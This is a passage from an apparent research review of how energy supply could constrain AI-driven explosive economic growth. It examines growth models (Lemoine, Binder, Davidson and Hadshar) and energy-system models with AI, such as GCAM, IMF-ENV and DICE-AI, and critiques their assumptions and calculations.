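Newer construction plans imply something similar for data centres alone. OpenAI's Stargate project has a budget of $500 billion and should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Running continuously at 9 gigawatts would use 79 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost $7.9 billion at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. If the equipment lasts five years, electricity would make up about 7% of the combined cost of the project and its electricity. The share would be higher with cheaper chips or more expensive electricity.

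However, chips can't run without power, and buying more of them doesn't change that. Electricity's share of costs is small only because electricity is cheap compared with the hardware. To cover its costs over five years, a project like Stargate would have to earn about $1.37 for every kilowatt-hour it used. Once its owners had paid for the chips, they would lose less by running them than by switching them off, even if electricity rose from ten cents to a dollar per kilowatt-hour. In a shortage, they could outbid most other users, and electricity's share of their costs would rise sharply.

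Computing can grow to some extent without more energy. According to Epoch AI's figures, graphics chips draw about 40% of the power in AI data centres, with cooling and other equipment taking the rest. If engineers could eliminate those other uses, the same supply would run two and a half times as many chips. Replacing the chips offers larger gains, because the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that pace, computing could grow faster than 30% a year with no extra power. If chips have room for a 200-fold improvement, as *GATE*'s 16-bit figures suggest, this could go on for about 16 years.

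In computing, almost nothing can replace energy on any given day, but it is quite easy to use less of it for the same work over a decade. Demand has grown faster than these savings. AI data centres had a total power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### Tenfold and hundredfold expansions

None of these studies covers a period of anything like explosive growth. The short-run estimates come from years in which energy prices changed a lot but energy use changed by only a few percent. Using the CES formula means assuming, without data, that σ stays the same for changes of any size.

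The true elasticity could rise or fall as the economy expands. Çakır Melek and Orak find that equipment has become a better substitute for energy since the mid-1970s, and AI might continue that trend. But substitution in physical processes has to get harder near the thermodynamic minimum, just as adding insulation to an already well-insulated furnace saves little energy.

Stern and Kander estimate that Sweden's effective energy supply grew by at least 3.3% a year after 1850, a 130-fold increase by 2000. American equipment grew 80-fold in about a third of that time. Energy did not come to dominate costs in either economy, so energy costs don't rule out a hundredfold expansion in principle. But both countries could keep adding energy at a tolerable price. The American figure also includes software and adjusts for improvements in computers, so it doesn't show what would happen with 80 times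 as many furnaces and lorries.

The energy-saving response to the shocks of the 1970s took decades to build up, whereas an economy growing 30% a year would expand a hundredfold in under 18 years. Newer machines and automated research would shorten that lag, but no existing study shows by how much.

Suppose everything except energy grew a hundredfold, with energy starting at 6% of costs and effective energy staying fixed. With the Swedish σ of about 0.65, output would rise 39-fold. With a σ of 0.1, which is still higher than the quarterly data suggest, it would rise by 37%. For an explosion lasting a decade or two, it is safer to set σ close to the short-run estimates and model energy-saving technology separately, with its own rate of progress. The modeller then has to explain how quickly the economy can expand its effective energy supply, which a long-run elasticity would leave implicit.

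## Models in which the economy produces its own energy

If an economy can build power plants as readily as it builds robots, investment can increase the energy supply too, and growth depends on how quickly the economy can use energy to produce more energy. Derek Lemoine's *Climbing the Energy Ladder* is the fullest growth model of this process. Its title refers to an argument in the first version, from May 2025. Lemoine suggested that societies had to get rich on coal, then on oil, before they could afford solar power, because learning to drill for oil or make solar panels has a high upfront cost. A December 2025 revision drops this argument and adds an unfinished simulation of climate policy, but the growth results are the same in both versions.

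Final output in the model is Cobb-Douglas:

Y = A·L^0.7·K^0.25·E^0.05

L, K and E are the labour, capital and energy left over after the economy has produced its energy. Lemoine holds A constant in nearly all of the analysis, so that any lasting growth in output per person has to come from energy. In his simulations, the population grows by 1% a year and people save a quarter of output.

### Four ways of getting energy

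Lemoine classifies energy resources by what the economy must do to get energy from them.

| Resource | Example | How the economy gets energy | Output per person without technical progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvested | Wood, crops | Labour and capital work a fixed area of land | Shrinks as population grows |
| Mined | Coal | Labour, capital and energy open a mine; labour and capital then dig out the coal | Constant |
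| Tapped | Oil, gas | Labour, capital and energy drill a well, which then flows by itself | Constant, or shrinks |
| Manufactured | Solar panels | Labour, capital and energy make panels, which then run by themselves | Constant, shrinks or grows |

With harvested energy, a growing population has less land per person, so technology has to improve just to keep living standards from falling. If energy received half of income and land received half of energy's share, population growth of 1% a year would require technical progress of 0.25% a year.

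Coal removes this drag because people can open more mines. Doubling the workers, machines and mines doubles the coal, so energy can keep up with population. But it can't grow faster than population for long, because mining takes labour. Lemoine calls this "energy-enabled growth". Any technical progress now raises output per person, although energy by itself does not.

Oil wells create a new way for output per person to shrink, because extra workers can't get more oil from a well that has already been drilled. If energy is hard to replace in drilling and each well yields too little, there isn't enough energy to drill the next wells. The resulting decline is only 0.03% a year in Lemoine's simulation. Output per person can also shrink if energy is easy to substitute for other inputs and wells are very productive, because drilling then uses up deposits faster than prospectors find them.

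### Solar panels made with solar energy

Solar panels also produce energy without further work, but manufacturers don't have to find them underground. The stock of panels, R, changes according to

dR/dt = F(labour, capital, energy) − d·R

where F is the number of new panels a year and d is the fraction that wears out. Each panel supplies Q units of energy a year. F is a CES function in which energy has the weight κ and the productivity A_E. Its σ measures how easily energy replaces labour and capital in making panels. This is separate from σ in final output, which Lemoine sets to 1.

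The outcome depends on whether A_E·Q, the productivity of energy in making more energy, exceeds a threshold:

χ = (d + n)·[(d + i)/(κ·(d + n))]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here n is population growth and i is the rate at which people discount the future.

- If σ is below 1 and A_E·Q is below χ, output per person shrinks. Keeping up the supply of panels would take more energy than the economy has.
- If σ is below 1 and A_E·Q is above χ, output per person settles at a constant level. Energy is plentiful enough, but making panels still takes labour.
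- If σ is above 1 and A_E·Q is below χ, output per person is constant here too.
- If σ is above 1 and A_E·Q is above χ, energy displaces labour and capital from panel-making altogether. Panels then supply the energy for more panels, and energy per person grows without limit.

When σ is exactly 1, output per person is constant whatever the productivity.

The shrinking case is mostly theoretical. With Lemoine's parameters, panels would fall below the threshold only if they took more than 50 years to return the energy invested in them, even with unlimited labour and capital. Today's panels take roughly one year.

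The growing case is weakened instead by its assumption that energy and other inputs are substitutes in producing energy (Lemoine simulates it with σ = 2). Lemoine himself thinks energy is plausibly a complement in drilling for oil, and cites Koesler and Schymura's estimate for mining in support. The assumption also implies that a solar panel factory could run on electricity without machines or workers, which is hard to imagine.

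Even with these favourable assumptions, output per person grows by only 0.2–0.3% a year in Lemoine's simulation. We can reproduce this from his formulas. Let r be the energy that new panels supply each year per unit of energy spent on making them. Energy per person then grows at r − i − d, where i is the discount rate (1.5%) and d is the rate of wear (0.5%). Lemoine sets A_E·Q at twice the threshold, which makes r equal to 5.4%, so energy per person grows by 3.4% a year.

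Very little of that growth reaches output. Capital can grow as fast as output, but labour per person cannot grow at all, so

g_Y = 0.25·g_Y + 0.05·g_E, which gives g_Y = g_E/15

Energy growth of 3.4% therefore adds only 0.23% a year to output per person.

### How fast energy could multiply

The accumulation equation behind this result is simple. If the economy puts a fraction s of its energy into making panels,

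growth rate of energy = r·s − d

Suppose panels take one year to return the energy invested in them, so r is 100%. Suppose also that the economy reinvests half its energy and that 4% of panels wear out each year, which corresponds to a life of about 25 years. Energy then grows by 100% × 0.5 − 4% = 46% a year.

This is far above anything in Lemoine's simulation, mainly because his panels take 18 years to return their energy. That figure follows from his setting productivity at twice the threshold, not from data on real panels. The assumption is convenient for showing that growth can happen, but it is little guide to how fast. His formulas imply that the planner eventually puts about 90% of all energy back into panels, so a lack of reinvestment does not explain the difference.

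The next table varies the payback time, assuming that half of the energy is reinvested and wear is 4%. The last column subtracts population growth of 1% and then applies Lemoine's one-fifteenth rule.

| Time for panels to return their energy | Growth in energy | Long-run growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 18 years | −1% | −0.1% |
| 5 years | 6% | 0.3% |
| 18 months | 29% | 1.9% |
| 1 year | 46% | 3.0% |

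Even 46% growth in energy would not make Lemoine's economy explosive, because people still do the work in the rest of the economy. If machines did that work too, labour could be accumulated like capital, and the equation for output would change to g_Y = 0.95·g_Y + 0.05·g_E. Output would then grow as fast as energy in the long run. This is an inference from his production function. Because the exponent on energy is only 0.05, it would take about 27 years to close half of any gap between the growth rates of machines and energy. Until then, growth would depend mostly on how fast the economy could build machines.

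Reinvesting half of all energy also leaves only half for the rest of the economy. Under Lemoine's Cobb-Douglas function, this would reduce final output by just 3%. In a CES function with a 6% energy share, the loss would be 6% at σ = 0.5, 32% at σ = 0.1 and 47% at σ = 0.02. The short-run estimates of σ are at the low end of this range. The economy might therefore have to give up a third or more of its final output at first, or start by reinvesting less energy and grow more slowly.

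### Energy return and payback time

Researchers who study energy systems often worry about EROI, the energy return on energy invested. Their estimates of the minimum EROI a society needs range from 1.1 to 15. Some fear a "net energy cliff", where so much energy goes into producing energy that too little is left for anything else.

Lemoine brings this idea into growth theory with an unusual definition:

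EROI = (energy invested + increase in energy supply)/energy invested

This ratio covers the whole economy at one moment, rather than one panel over its lifetime. For energy to keep up with population, the ratio must exceed 1 + n, where n is the population growth rate, or 1.01 if population grows by 1%. If energy per person is also growing, the ratio must be higher.

In the model, EROI depends on economic choices as well as engineering. If panels improve and energy easily replaces other inputs, manufacturers use more energy and less labour, which can lower EROI. In the simulation with growing energy, EROI falls to about 1.05 even as energy becomes abundant. An economy can therefore have a low or falling EROI without running out of energy.

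The definition causes a problem when Lemoine calibrates the runs with constant output per person. He sets the model's EROI to 7.75, an engineering estimate for solar power. In his formula, with energy growing by 1% a year, this means only one unit of energy in 675 goes into making panels. An ordinary lifetime EROI of 7.75 would mean about one unit in eight. His theoretical results are unaffected, but the calibrated runs use far less energy to produce energy than the engineering estimate implies.

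Lifetime EROI is also a poor guide to how fast energy supply can grow, because it ignores how quickly a panel returns the energy used to make it. For explosive growth, that matters more than how long the panel lasts. Suppose one panel returns that energy in one year and lasts 10 years, while another takes three years and lasts 30. Both have an EROI of 10. If the economy reinvests half of its energy in new panels, supply grows by 40% a year with the first panel and 13% with the second.

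### Robots and panels that build each other

Lemoine's last case drops the assumption that energy can replace everything else in a panel factory. Robots and energy make the panels, and robots and energy also make the robots:

new panels = A_E·(robots)^a·(energy)^(1−a)

new robots = A_B·(robots)^b·(energy)^(1−b)

Both functions are Cobb-Douglas, so σ is 1. With people in the factories, σ = 1 gave constant output per person. Here energy can grow indefinitely because the economy can reproduce both inputs. If it doubles its robots and its energy, it can build twice as many of each. This is Proposition 8 in the paper, and it holds if

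A_E·Q > χ₀ = [(i + d)/(1 − a)]·{[(1 − a)·b/(a·(1 − b))]·[(i + v)/(b·A_B)]^(1/(1−b))}^a

where v is the fraction of robots that wears out each year. In words, panels must yield enough energy to cover their own wear and people's impatience, and to help build the robots that will make the next panels. The threshold falls if robots become easier to build or last longer.

The formula is much simpler if robots and energy matter equally in both factories, so that a and b are both ½. The condition becomes

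A_E·Q·A_B > 4·(i + d)·(i + v)

Better robots can therefore make up for worse panels. Suppose in one year, a robot using one unit of energy can build either another robot or panels that supply one more unit of energy a year. If 4% of panels and 10% of robots wear out annually, the left side is 1 and the right side is about 0.025. Robots and energy would then grow by about 42% a year per person. If robots were half as good at building robots, growth would drop to 27%. Lemoine doesn't simulate the robot case, so these rates come from solving the model for an invented example.

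Earlier work addresses a similar question about robots alone. In *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, Mookherjee and Ray (2022) look for conditions under which an economy keeps growing while labour's share of income declines. Machines must be able to do the work in every sector, some households must be patient enough to keep investing, and robot production must meet a "self-replication condition". As Lemoine describes an earlier version, an extra robot must be able to produce sufficiently more than one further robot, even once robots are made without human labour.

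This resembles a requirement that EROI be above 1, with robots in place of energy. But a robot that can build two copies of itself still cannot set off lasting growth without power for the copies. Lemoine's Proposition 8 can be read as a joint condition on robots and energy, in which each must be able to expand fast enough to supply the other.

Lemoine's robots make only panels and other robots, though, not final goods, so output per person still grows at one-fifteenth the rate of energy. In the example above, 42% growth in robots and energy would raise output per person by less than 3% a year.

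### What research would add

The economies that grow in Lemoine's model grow exponentially rather than hyperbolically, because a given amount of energy always yields the same amount of new energy and no one is trying to improve the panels. The results below are for a case Lemoine does not derive, in which research can raise productivity but ideas get harder to find. They are inferences that combine his model with the semi-endogenous condition from Erdil and Besiroglu, taking λ/φ as 0.32 and population as constant.

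If research improves only the production of final goods, and people still do most of the work there, growth remains exponential. Steady growth then requires

g_Y = 0.05·g_E/(1 − 0.25 − 0.32)

Output grows at about one-ninth the rate of energy instead of one-fifteenth. If energy grew by 46% a year, output would grow by 5.3%, which is fast by historical standards but well short of explosive.

If robots also replace people in final production, the earlier Cobb-Douglas result applies, and output would grow hyperbolically even with a fixed energy supply. But if energy is a complement to the other inputs in final production, its effective supply still has to keep pace with output.

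Energy growth would become hyperbolic if research on the panels themselves raised r, the annual return on invested energy, and research spending grew with energy supply. Each expansion of energy supply would then lead to more research, which would speed up the next expansion. Energy supply already grows in proportion to its size, so β is 1, and any positive λ/φ takes β + λ/φ above 1.

The acceleration would be gradual. By the formula used earlier for GATE, with λ set to 1, energy supply would have to increase about 17-fold for its growth rate to double. From an initial growth rate of 46% a year, this would take roughly four and a half years. Since r cannot rise forever, the payback time would eventually approach a physical minimum.

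Land might stop the process sooner. Lemoine treats good sites for panels as effectively unlimited, which he thinks is reasonable for a long time. This assumption is fair at the growth rates he simulates, where energy use would take about a century to reach 1% of the sunlight falling on the Earth, but at 46% a year it would take 12 years. If panels improved, the growth rate could not quite triple before energy use reached that level. He also treats minerals as unlimited and leaves out the time needed to build panel factories.

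### Reproducing the whole economy

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) takes a more detailed approach, treating power stations as one of many kinds of equipment that an automated economy has to reproduce. Binder starts with American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and replaces workers with robots and computers. He then uses a method worked out by John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested everything.

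Each industry in these calculations needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so nothing can replace energy and σ is in effect zero. With a fixed energy supply, such an economy could hardly grow. Binder finds that it could double about once a year if it builds more wells, power stations and grids along with everything else. Once energy is fully reproducible, the difficulty of replacing it no longer limits output. Energy still constrains growth, because energy equipment takes a lot of machinery and materials to build.

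The energy source makes a large difference. This table gives results from the technical series behind the article, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, for factories that run around the clock except for realistic downtime.

| Energy source | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 120% | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing 5 times the capital | 79% | 14 months |
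| Nuclear power at projected 2030 costs | 65% | 17 months |
| Solar power with 4 hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs | 57% | 18 months |

Fossil fuels have the best figures in the table but could not power many doublings. Binder calculates that building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would largely exhaust oil reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

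All four rates are upper limits, because they leave nothing for people to consume and assume no additional construction delays. Binder's summary allows for consumption, delays, and costlier mining and fuel, and arrives at about 38% a year. But before the allowances for delays and consumption, its growth rate is about one and a half times the solar rate. Making similar allowances to the solar rate would give only a little over 20%. This rough extrapolation suggests that the choice of energy source could determine whether growth passes the 30% threshold.

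The solar figure may be too high. In the online discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Other readers thought computer chips would be harder to scale up than energy. The growth rates could also be too low, because they assume the production methods in tables from 2017, and an automated economy would surely find better ones. Binder considers more advanced energy technology in a later part of the series.

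The economy would also need time to reach these rates, because today it makes many consumer goods and relatively few machine tools. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two years to double again. The first doubling corresponds to growth of 19% a year, which is more than ten times the recent growth rate of world energy supply.

### Robot doubling times and the energy they need

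*The Industrial Explosion* makes similar estimates without modelling an energy sector. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), who wrote it for the research organisation Forethought, describe it as a rough research note. They use two methods to estimate that a fully automated economy could at first double its number of robots in about a year.

1. American manufacturers produce about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of physical capital they own. If all that value were new capital, the stock would double in roughly two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.
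2. A robot that does as much work as six human labourers would earn about $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would raise the cost, which brings the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labour might halve that.

Both methods use prices, so they count energy only at its current price. The second also assumes that a robot's work will still be worth as much as it is now when robots are abundant. Davidson and Hadshar are not certain of the one-year figure, and at one point put the initial doubling time at "a few years".

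They expect growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper to make. They estimate from the cost histories of other industries that the growth rate would double after the number of robots had doubled one to five times. Their figure for the whole economy is three doublings, or an eightfold increase, based on the same research by Bloom and colleagues as the 0.32 used above. The 17-fold increase in the earlier calculation is larger because it allows for the time research takes to catch up with a growing economy.

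Davidson and Hadshar think robots could eventually double in number in days or weeks. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which shows that some complex things can reproduce that fast. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that resource shortages would stop growth before then, because economies have always found ways around shortages. They expect energy to set the final limit, and estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each.

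Getting there from today's roughly 100,000 humanoid robots would take 30 doublings. For the first 21, the robots would use less power than the world already produces, not counting the energy needed to build them. The last nine would require the energy supply to grow to about 500 times its present size. If each robot used one kilowatt, as Binder assumes, energy would become a constraint about three doublings earlier.

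Those final doublings are also the ones Davidson and Hadshar expect to be fastest, but payback time limits their speed. As *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out, an economy that runs on solar panels cannot grow faster than the panels can return the energy used to make them. Even if all energy went into new panels and none wore out, a payback time of one year would mean a doubling time of at least eight months, so nine doublings would take more than six years. For energy to double every week, panels would have to generate the energy used to make them in ten days.

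Panels like that would probably be far lighter and less durable than today's, which contain a lot of glass and metal so that they can survive decades outdoors. An economy that expects to replace its whole energy system within a few years has little reason to spend energy on making panels last that long. In an interview with Forethought, Binder discusses why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure.

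## Energy-system models that include AI

Growth theorists usually represent energy with one or two symbols. Energy modellers represent coal plants, solar farms, fuel markets and power grids separately, but usually take economic growth from an outside forecast. Several groups have recently added AI to energy models, which can show in more detail how electricity supply would respond to AI's demand. But these models can be used to study explosive growth only if they also let AI raise the growth rate, and very few do.

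### Computing as an industry

The Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM) simulates energy, land and climate together. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI computing to its American economy as a new industry, alongside cement and chemicals. The industry's electricity use is

E = S·γ

where S is the amount of computation per year and γ is the energy that each unit takes, including cooling and networking. Kim and colleagues choose the path of γ. GCAM calculates S from income and price, using an elasticity for each. In the baseline, a 1% rise in income raises demand for computation by 2.5%, and a 1% rise in price lowers it by 0.7%.

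| Scenario | Energy efficiency of computing | Income elasticity | Price elasticity | Electricity used by AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Never improves | 2.5 | −0.7 | 420 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, 830 TWh in 2050 |
| Slow | Improves by about 11% a year | 2.5 | −0.7 | Below the baseline |
| Rapid | Improves by about 34% a year until 2035 | 2.5 | −0.7 | Implausibly low, according to Kim and colleagues |
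| Price tests | Never improves | 2.5 | −0.2 or −1.2 | Within 5% of the baseline |
| Income tests | Never improves | 1.6 or 3.5 | −0.7 | About 150% above the baseline by mid-century, with an elasticity of 3.5 |

The baseline figure for 2050 is about 10% of American electricity use. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI's electricity demand responds weakly to price and strongly to income, so higher prices alone would do little to limit it.

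However, the elasticities are assumptions, and the tests don't measure how AI's customers behave. If changing the price elasticity by 0.5 moves demand by only 5%, the price of computing can't have changed by much more than 10%. If the price had doubled, demand would have fallen by 13% with an elasticity of −0.2 and by 56% with −1.2. Price could therefore matter a great deal in a severe electricity shortage. The baseline income elasticity of 2.5 is also high compared with the range of 1.6–2.0 that Kim and colleagues cite for comparable services.

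The baseline demand for computing grows very slowly by recent standards. With γ fixed, computation doubles along with electricity use between 2030 and 2050, whereas Nvidia's installed capacity has been doubling about every ten months. This probably explains why efficiency gains close to the historical pace produce implausibly low electricity use in the Rapid scenario.

GCAM is a partial-equilibrium model. Prices balance supply and demand in the energy markets, but GDP follows a path set outside the model, and Kim and colleagues describe no way for AI to change it. We could set that path to explosive growth. If income grew by 30% a year, the baseline elasticity would make demand for computation almost double every year. Within five years of 2030, AI would need more electricity than the whole country is projected to consume in 2050. Even if GCAM couldn't supply that much electricity, the shortage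 would not slow the growth that caused it.

### Supply and prices in the IMF's model

In a general-equilibrium model, all sectors compete for the same labour and capital, so building power stations leaves less for everything else. *Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) uses IMF-ENV, a model of this type from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It has 36 sectors and 25 regions, which trade with one another. Firms combine their inputs through CES functions, and electricity comes from eight technologies, including coal, gas, nuclear, solar and wind.

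In IMF-ENV, higher demand for electricity raises its price. Power companies then generate more, and other users cut back. The extra generation also requires the transmission and distribution grid to expand.

Bogmans and colleagues start from forecasts that data centres' power demand will grow each year until 2030 by 22% in the United States, 13% in Europe and 10% in China. They then raise the productivity of the information technology (IT) sector until its electricity use matches the forecasts. Higher productivity makes IT services cheaper, so customers buy more of them and the sector uses more power.

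| Change by 2030, relative to a future without the AI boom | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | +8% | +3% | +2% |
| Electricity price, if solar, wind and the grid can expand as needed | +0.9% | +0.45% | +0.35% |
| Electricity price, if solar and wind grow no faster than in the past five years and the grid gets no extra investment | +8.6% | +3.6% | +5.3% |

The limit on the grid raises prices more than the limit on solar and wind does. Without extra grid investment, more electricity for AI means less for other users. In the United States, this lowers the growth of energy-intensive manufacturing by 0.3 percentage points a year and GDP growth by 0.1 points. So in IMF-ENV, unlike GCAM, an electricity shortage can reduce economic growth.

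In the IMF-ENV model, AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to world growth between 2025 and 2030. That gain follows from the productivity increase that Bogmans and colleagues put in, and the model has no loop in which a richer economy develops better AI. Their method also implies, oddly, that a higher forecast for data centres' electricity use would make the economy grow faster, because matching it would take a larger productivity increase.

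The price results still help in judging how energy's unit cost might rise with scale, which the exponent η described earlier. The American results imply an η of about 0.1 if supply can expand as needed. With both limits in place, they imply an η of at least 1, assuming that the limits don't increase total supply. An η of 0.1 would barely slow explosive growth, while an η of 1 would end it before output had risen tenfold.

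We shouldn't extrapolate either number that far, because both come from an 8% change in supply, and part of the price rise under the limits reflects scarcity rather than higher production costs. But the difference between them suggests that the speed of grid construction could matter as much as the cost of generating electricity.

### Stocks, flows and feedback

System dynamics is a method of simulating how quantities build up and run down. A stock is a quantity at a given moment, such as the coal in the ground. A flow is the rate at which a stock changes, such as the coal miners dig up each year. Feedback occurs when a stock affects its own flows. It is reinforcing if growth leads to more growth, as when solar panels power a factory that makes more panels. It is balancing if growth slows further growth, as when miners exhaust the best seams.

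*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* uses this method to track energy demand, power plants and fuel reserves. The modellers assume that energy demand grows 15% a year for AI and 2% a year for other uses. Rising demand leads to orders for mines, reactors and solar panels, which add capacity once built. The simulation then computes which sources supply the energy and when they reach their limits. In it, solar panels cover the Earth's surface around 2100, and the oceans run out of deuterium, a fuel for nuclear fusion, in 2200.

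These dates depend mostly on the growth rate. If energy use grows exponentially at the rate r, it reaches a limit after

t = k/r

For a limit on annual energy use, k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present use. If the limit is all the sunlight reaching the Earth, k is 9.1, and energy use would reach the limit in 61 years at 15% growth or 455 years at 2%. A limit ten times higher would take only 15 more years to reach at 15% growth.

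The simulation's causal diagram includes a balancing loop in which scarce energy slows the growth of demand, but fixed growth rates override this loop when the simulation runs. AI can't make the economy grow faster because the model has no economy outside the energy industry. The results show how long a given rate of growth could last, but not whether AI would cause it.

The simulation also assumes that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but that is the share for all data centres. AI-focused data centres used only about a third of that, according to Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS*. Correcting this would make little difference, because at 15% growth AI would close a threefold gap in about seven years.

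*Feeding the Machine*, by Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, models data centres in much more detail. The model, built at the energy consultancy DNV, runs from 1980 to 2060 and has nine main feedback loops. In one reinforcing loop, more chip production makes chips cheaper, which makes computing cheaper and raises demand for chips. In a balancing loop, high energy costs push operators towards more efficient chips.

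Power and chips limit how many of the data centres that companies want can actually go up:

fraction built = the smaller of (available grid power ÷ power required) and (available chips ÷ chips required)

In the base run, the grid can add up to 15 gigawatts a year, which is enough that it doesn't limit data centres. Their energy use more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060, growing about 4% a year on average. When Özgün and colleagues cut the available grid power to half or a quarter, AI data centres start to run short of power in the 2030s.

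Growth in the base run is far below explosive rates. *Watts and Bots* (Harding and Moreno-Cruz, 2024) reports that American power stations had a total capacity of 1,144 gigawatts in 2021. Expanding that by 30% a year would require about 340 gigawatts of new capacity in the first year.

The model by Özgün and colleagues calculates the number of data centres, their efficiency and the price of computing. In it, demand from data centres also leads to more grid investment after a delay. It takes electricity prices from a separate model and growth in internet users from outside forecasts. Revenue from computing pays for more data centres but doesn't make the rest of the economy grow.

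The best-known system-dynamics model of growth is World3, the basis of the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, added data centres to a later version. World3 computes industrial growth, but in their version AI affects that growth only by adding pollution.

### Letting AI raise output

Harding and Moreno-Cruz estimate which tasks AI can do more cheaply, convert the savings into higher output in each of 55 American industries, and multiply that increase by the industry's energy use per dollar of output. They estimate that this adds 28 petajoules a year, or about 0.03% of American energy use. They assume that prices are fixed and energy is always available, so an energy shortage could not reduce the gain in output.

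En-ROADS, a climate simulator from MIT and the non-profit Climate Interactive, includes energy supply and an optional economic boost from AI. Users choose the boost's eventual size and how long it takes to reach it. The default is zero, because Climate Interactive considers the effect too uncertain. Without a boost, data centres' electricity use grows by less than 3% a year, from about 810 TWh in 2026 to 6,500 TWh in 2100.

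MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) reports a model run in which AI eventually raises gross world product by 25%. Warming by 2100 is then 3.6°C instead of 3.3°C, whereas emissions from AI's own electricity use add only about 0.1°C. This supports treating energy as an input to the whole economy, not only to computing. But the run is far from a test of explosive growth, because an economy growing by 30% a year would gain 25% in about ten months.

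AI raises growth through investment and research in DICE-AI, a version of the climate-economy model DICE. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, give it an AI sector with its own capital and labour. The sector's output, y, makes technology improve faster:

growth rate of A = g₀ + θ·(y − y₀)·A^(−β)

Here g₀ is the growth rate without extra AI, y₀ is the AI output implicit in the original forecast, and θ is the strength of AI's effect. β plays the same role as φ in the semi-endogenous models above. AI also raises capital's share of income as machines take over more work.

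In Ye and colleagues' model, a planner decides how much to invest in AI. In the more optimistic of two scenarios, output per person grows by 4.1% a year in 2100, compared with 1.8% without AI. Ye and colleagues call this explosive, but it is far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. They chose the parameters to resemble past industrial revolutions, so the result isn't an independent prediction.

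DICE-AI has no energy sector. Each dollar of capital causes a certain amount of emissions, which is higher for AI capital than for other capital. The economy can always get the energy it needs, so fossil fuels hold back growth only through climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions. In the optimistic scenario, these costs offset about a quarter of AI's economic gains with little climate policy and about 1% with an optimal carbon tax.

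### Who decides to build the power stations

In many growth models, a planner invests in whatever the economy will need, whereas real power companies have to guess what that will be. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models an investor who chooses how quickly to build new generation while demand from data centres fluctuates unpredictably. The investor may hold back because demand could fall short of forecasts, projects could fail, and too many new plants would lower the price each one earns. Electricity prices can then rise even when more power stations are obviously needed.

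This problem could be worse in an explosion. Investors would have to rely on forecasts about AI when committing to plants that last for decades, and a timing error of a few years would make a forecast wrong by a large factor. Models with a planner, such as *GATE*, leave this problem out, so they may overestimate how quickly energy supply would respond.

In *Power Couple?*, Gui and Dai (2026) model how energy supply affects AI development. A policymaker first chooses how much renewable capacity to provide, and a developer then chooses how capable to make its AI. If the market value of greater capability rises at least as fast as the energy it requires, the developer aims for the most capable AI possible, even if that takes fossil power. If value rises more slowly, energy costs limit capability, and extra renewable capacity lets the developer increase it. The model covers a single period, so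 it can't show whether better AI would pay for more energy later.

### Tasks, energy and climate in one model

A 2026 project proposal from CEMRACS, a French summer school in applied mathematics, would link automation and energy more closely. *Climate Mitigation amid Increased Energy Intensity following AI Adoption* outlines a climate-economy model with a task-based production sector that includes energy.

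The project concerns two opposing effects of automation on energy use. Automation could make production use more energy, which would delay the move away from fossil fuels, but workers who lose their jobs may buy less, which would reduce energy use. The proposal doesn't specify whether AI would raise the long-run growth rate, and no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

The table compares these models with *GATE* and Lemoine's model. Energy supply is fully endogenous only if producing energy uses labour, capital or machines that the economy could have used elsewhere. Growth is endogenous to AI only if AI's progress depends on choices inside the model and raises growth.

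| Model | Is energy supply endogenous? | Is growth endogenous to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| GCAM with AI computing (Kim and colleagues) | Partly: supply responds to prices, but GDP is unaffected | No |
| IMF-ENV (Bogmans and colleagues) | Yes | No: an imposed productivity increase raises GDP |
| *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* | Partly: plants follow demand until resources run out | No |
| *Feeding the Machine* (Özgün and colleagues) | Partly: grid investment responds to demand | No |
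| World3 with data centres (Guliyeva and colleagues) | No separate energy sector | No: AI only adds pollution |
| *Watts and Bots* (Harding and Moreno-Cruz) | No | No: a one-off gain in output |
| En-ROADS (Climate Interactive) | Partly: the energy mix responds to costs and policies | No: users choose the boost, which is zero by default |
| DICE-AI (Ye and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| *AI for AI* (Crosier and colleagues) | Partly: an investor chooses how fast to build | No |
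| *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai) | Partly: a policymaker chooses renewable capacity | No: a single period |
| CEMRACS proposal | Planned as part of production | Not specified |
| *GATE* | No: a ceiling on computation | Yes |
| Lemoine | Yes | No: robots can make panels and other robots, but AI does not improve |
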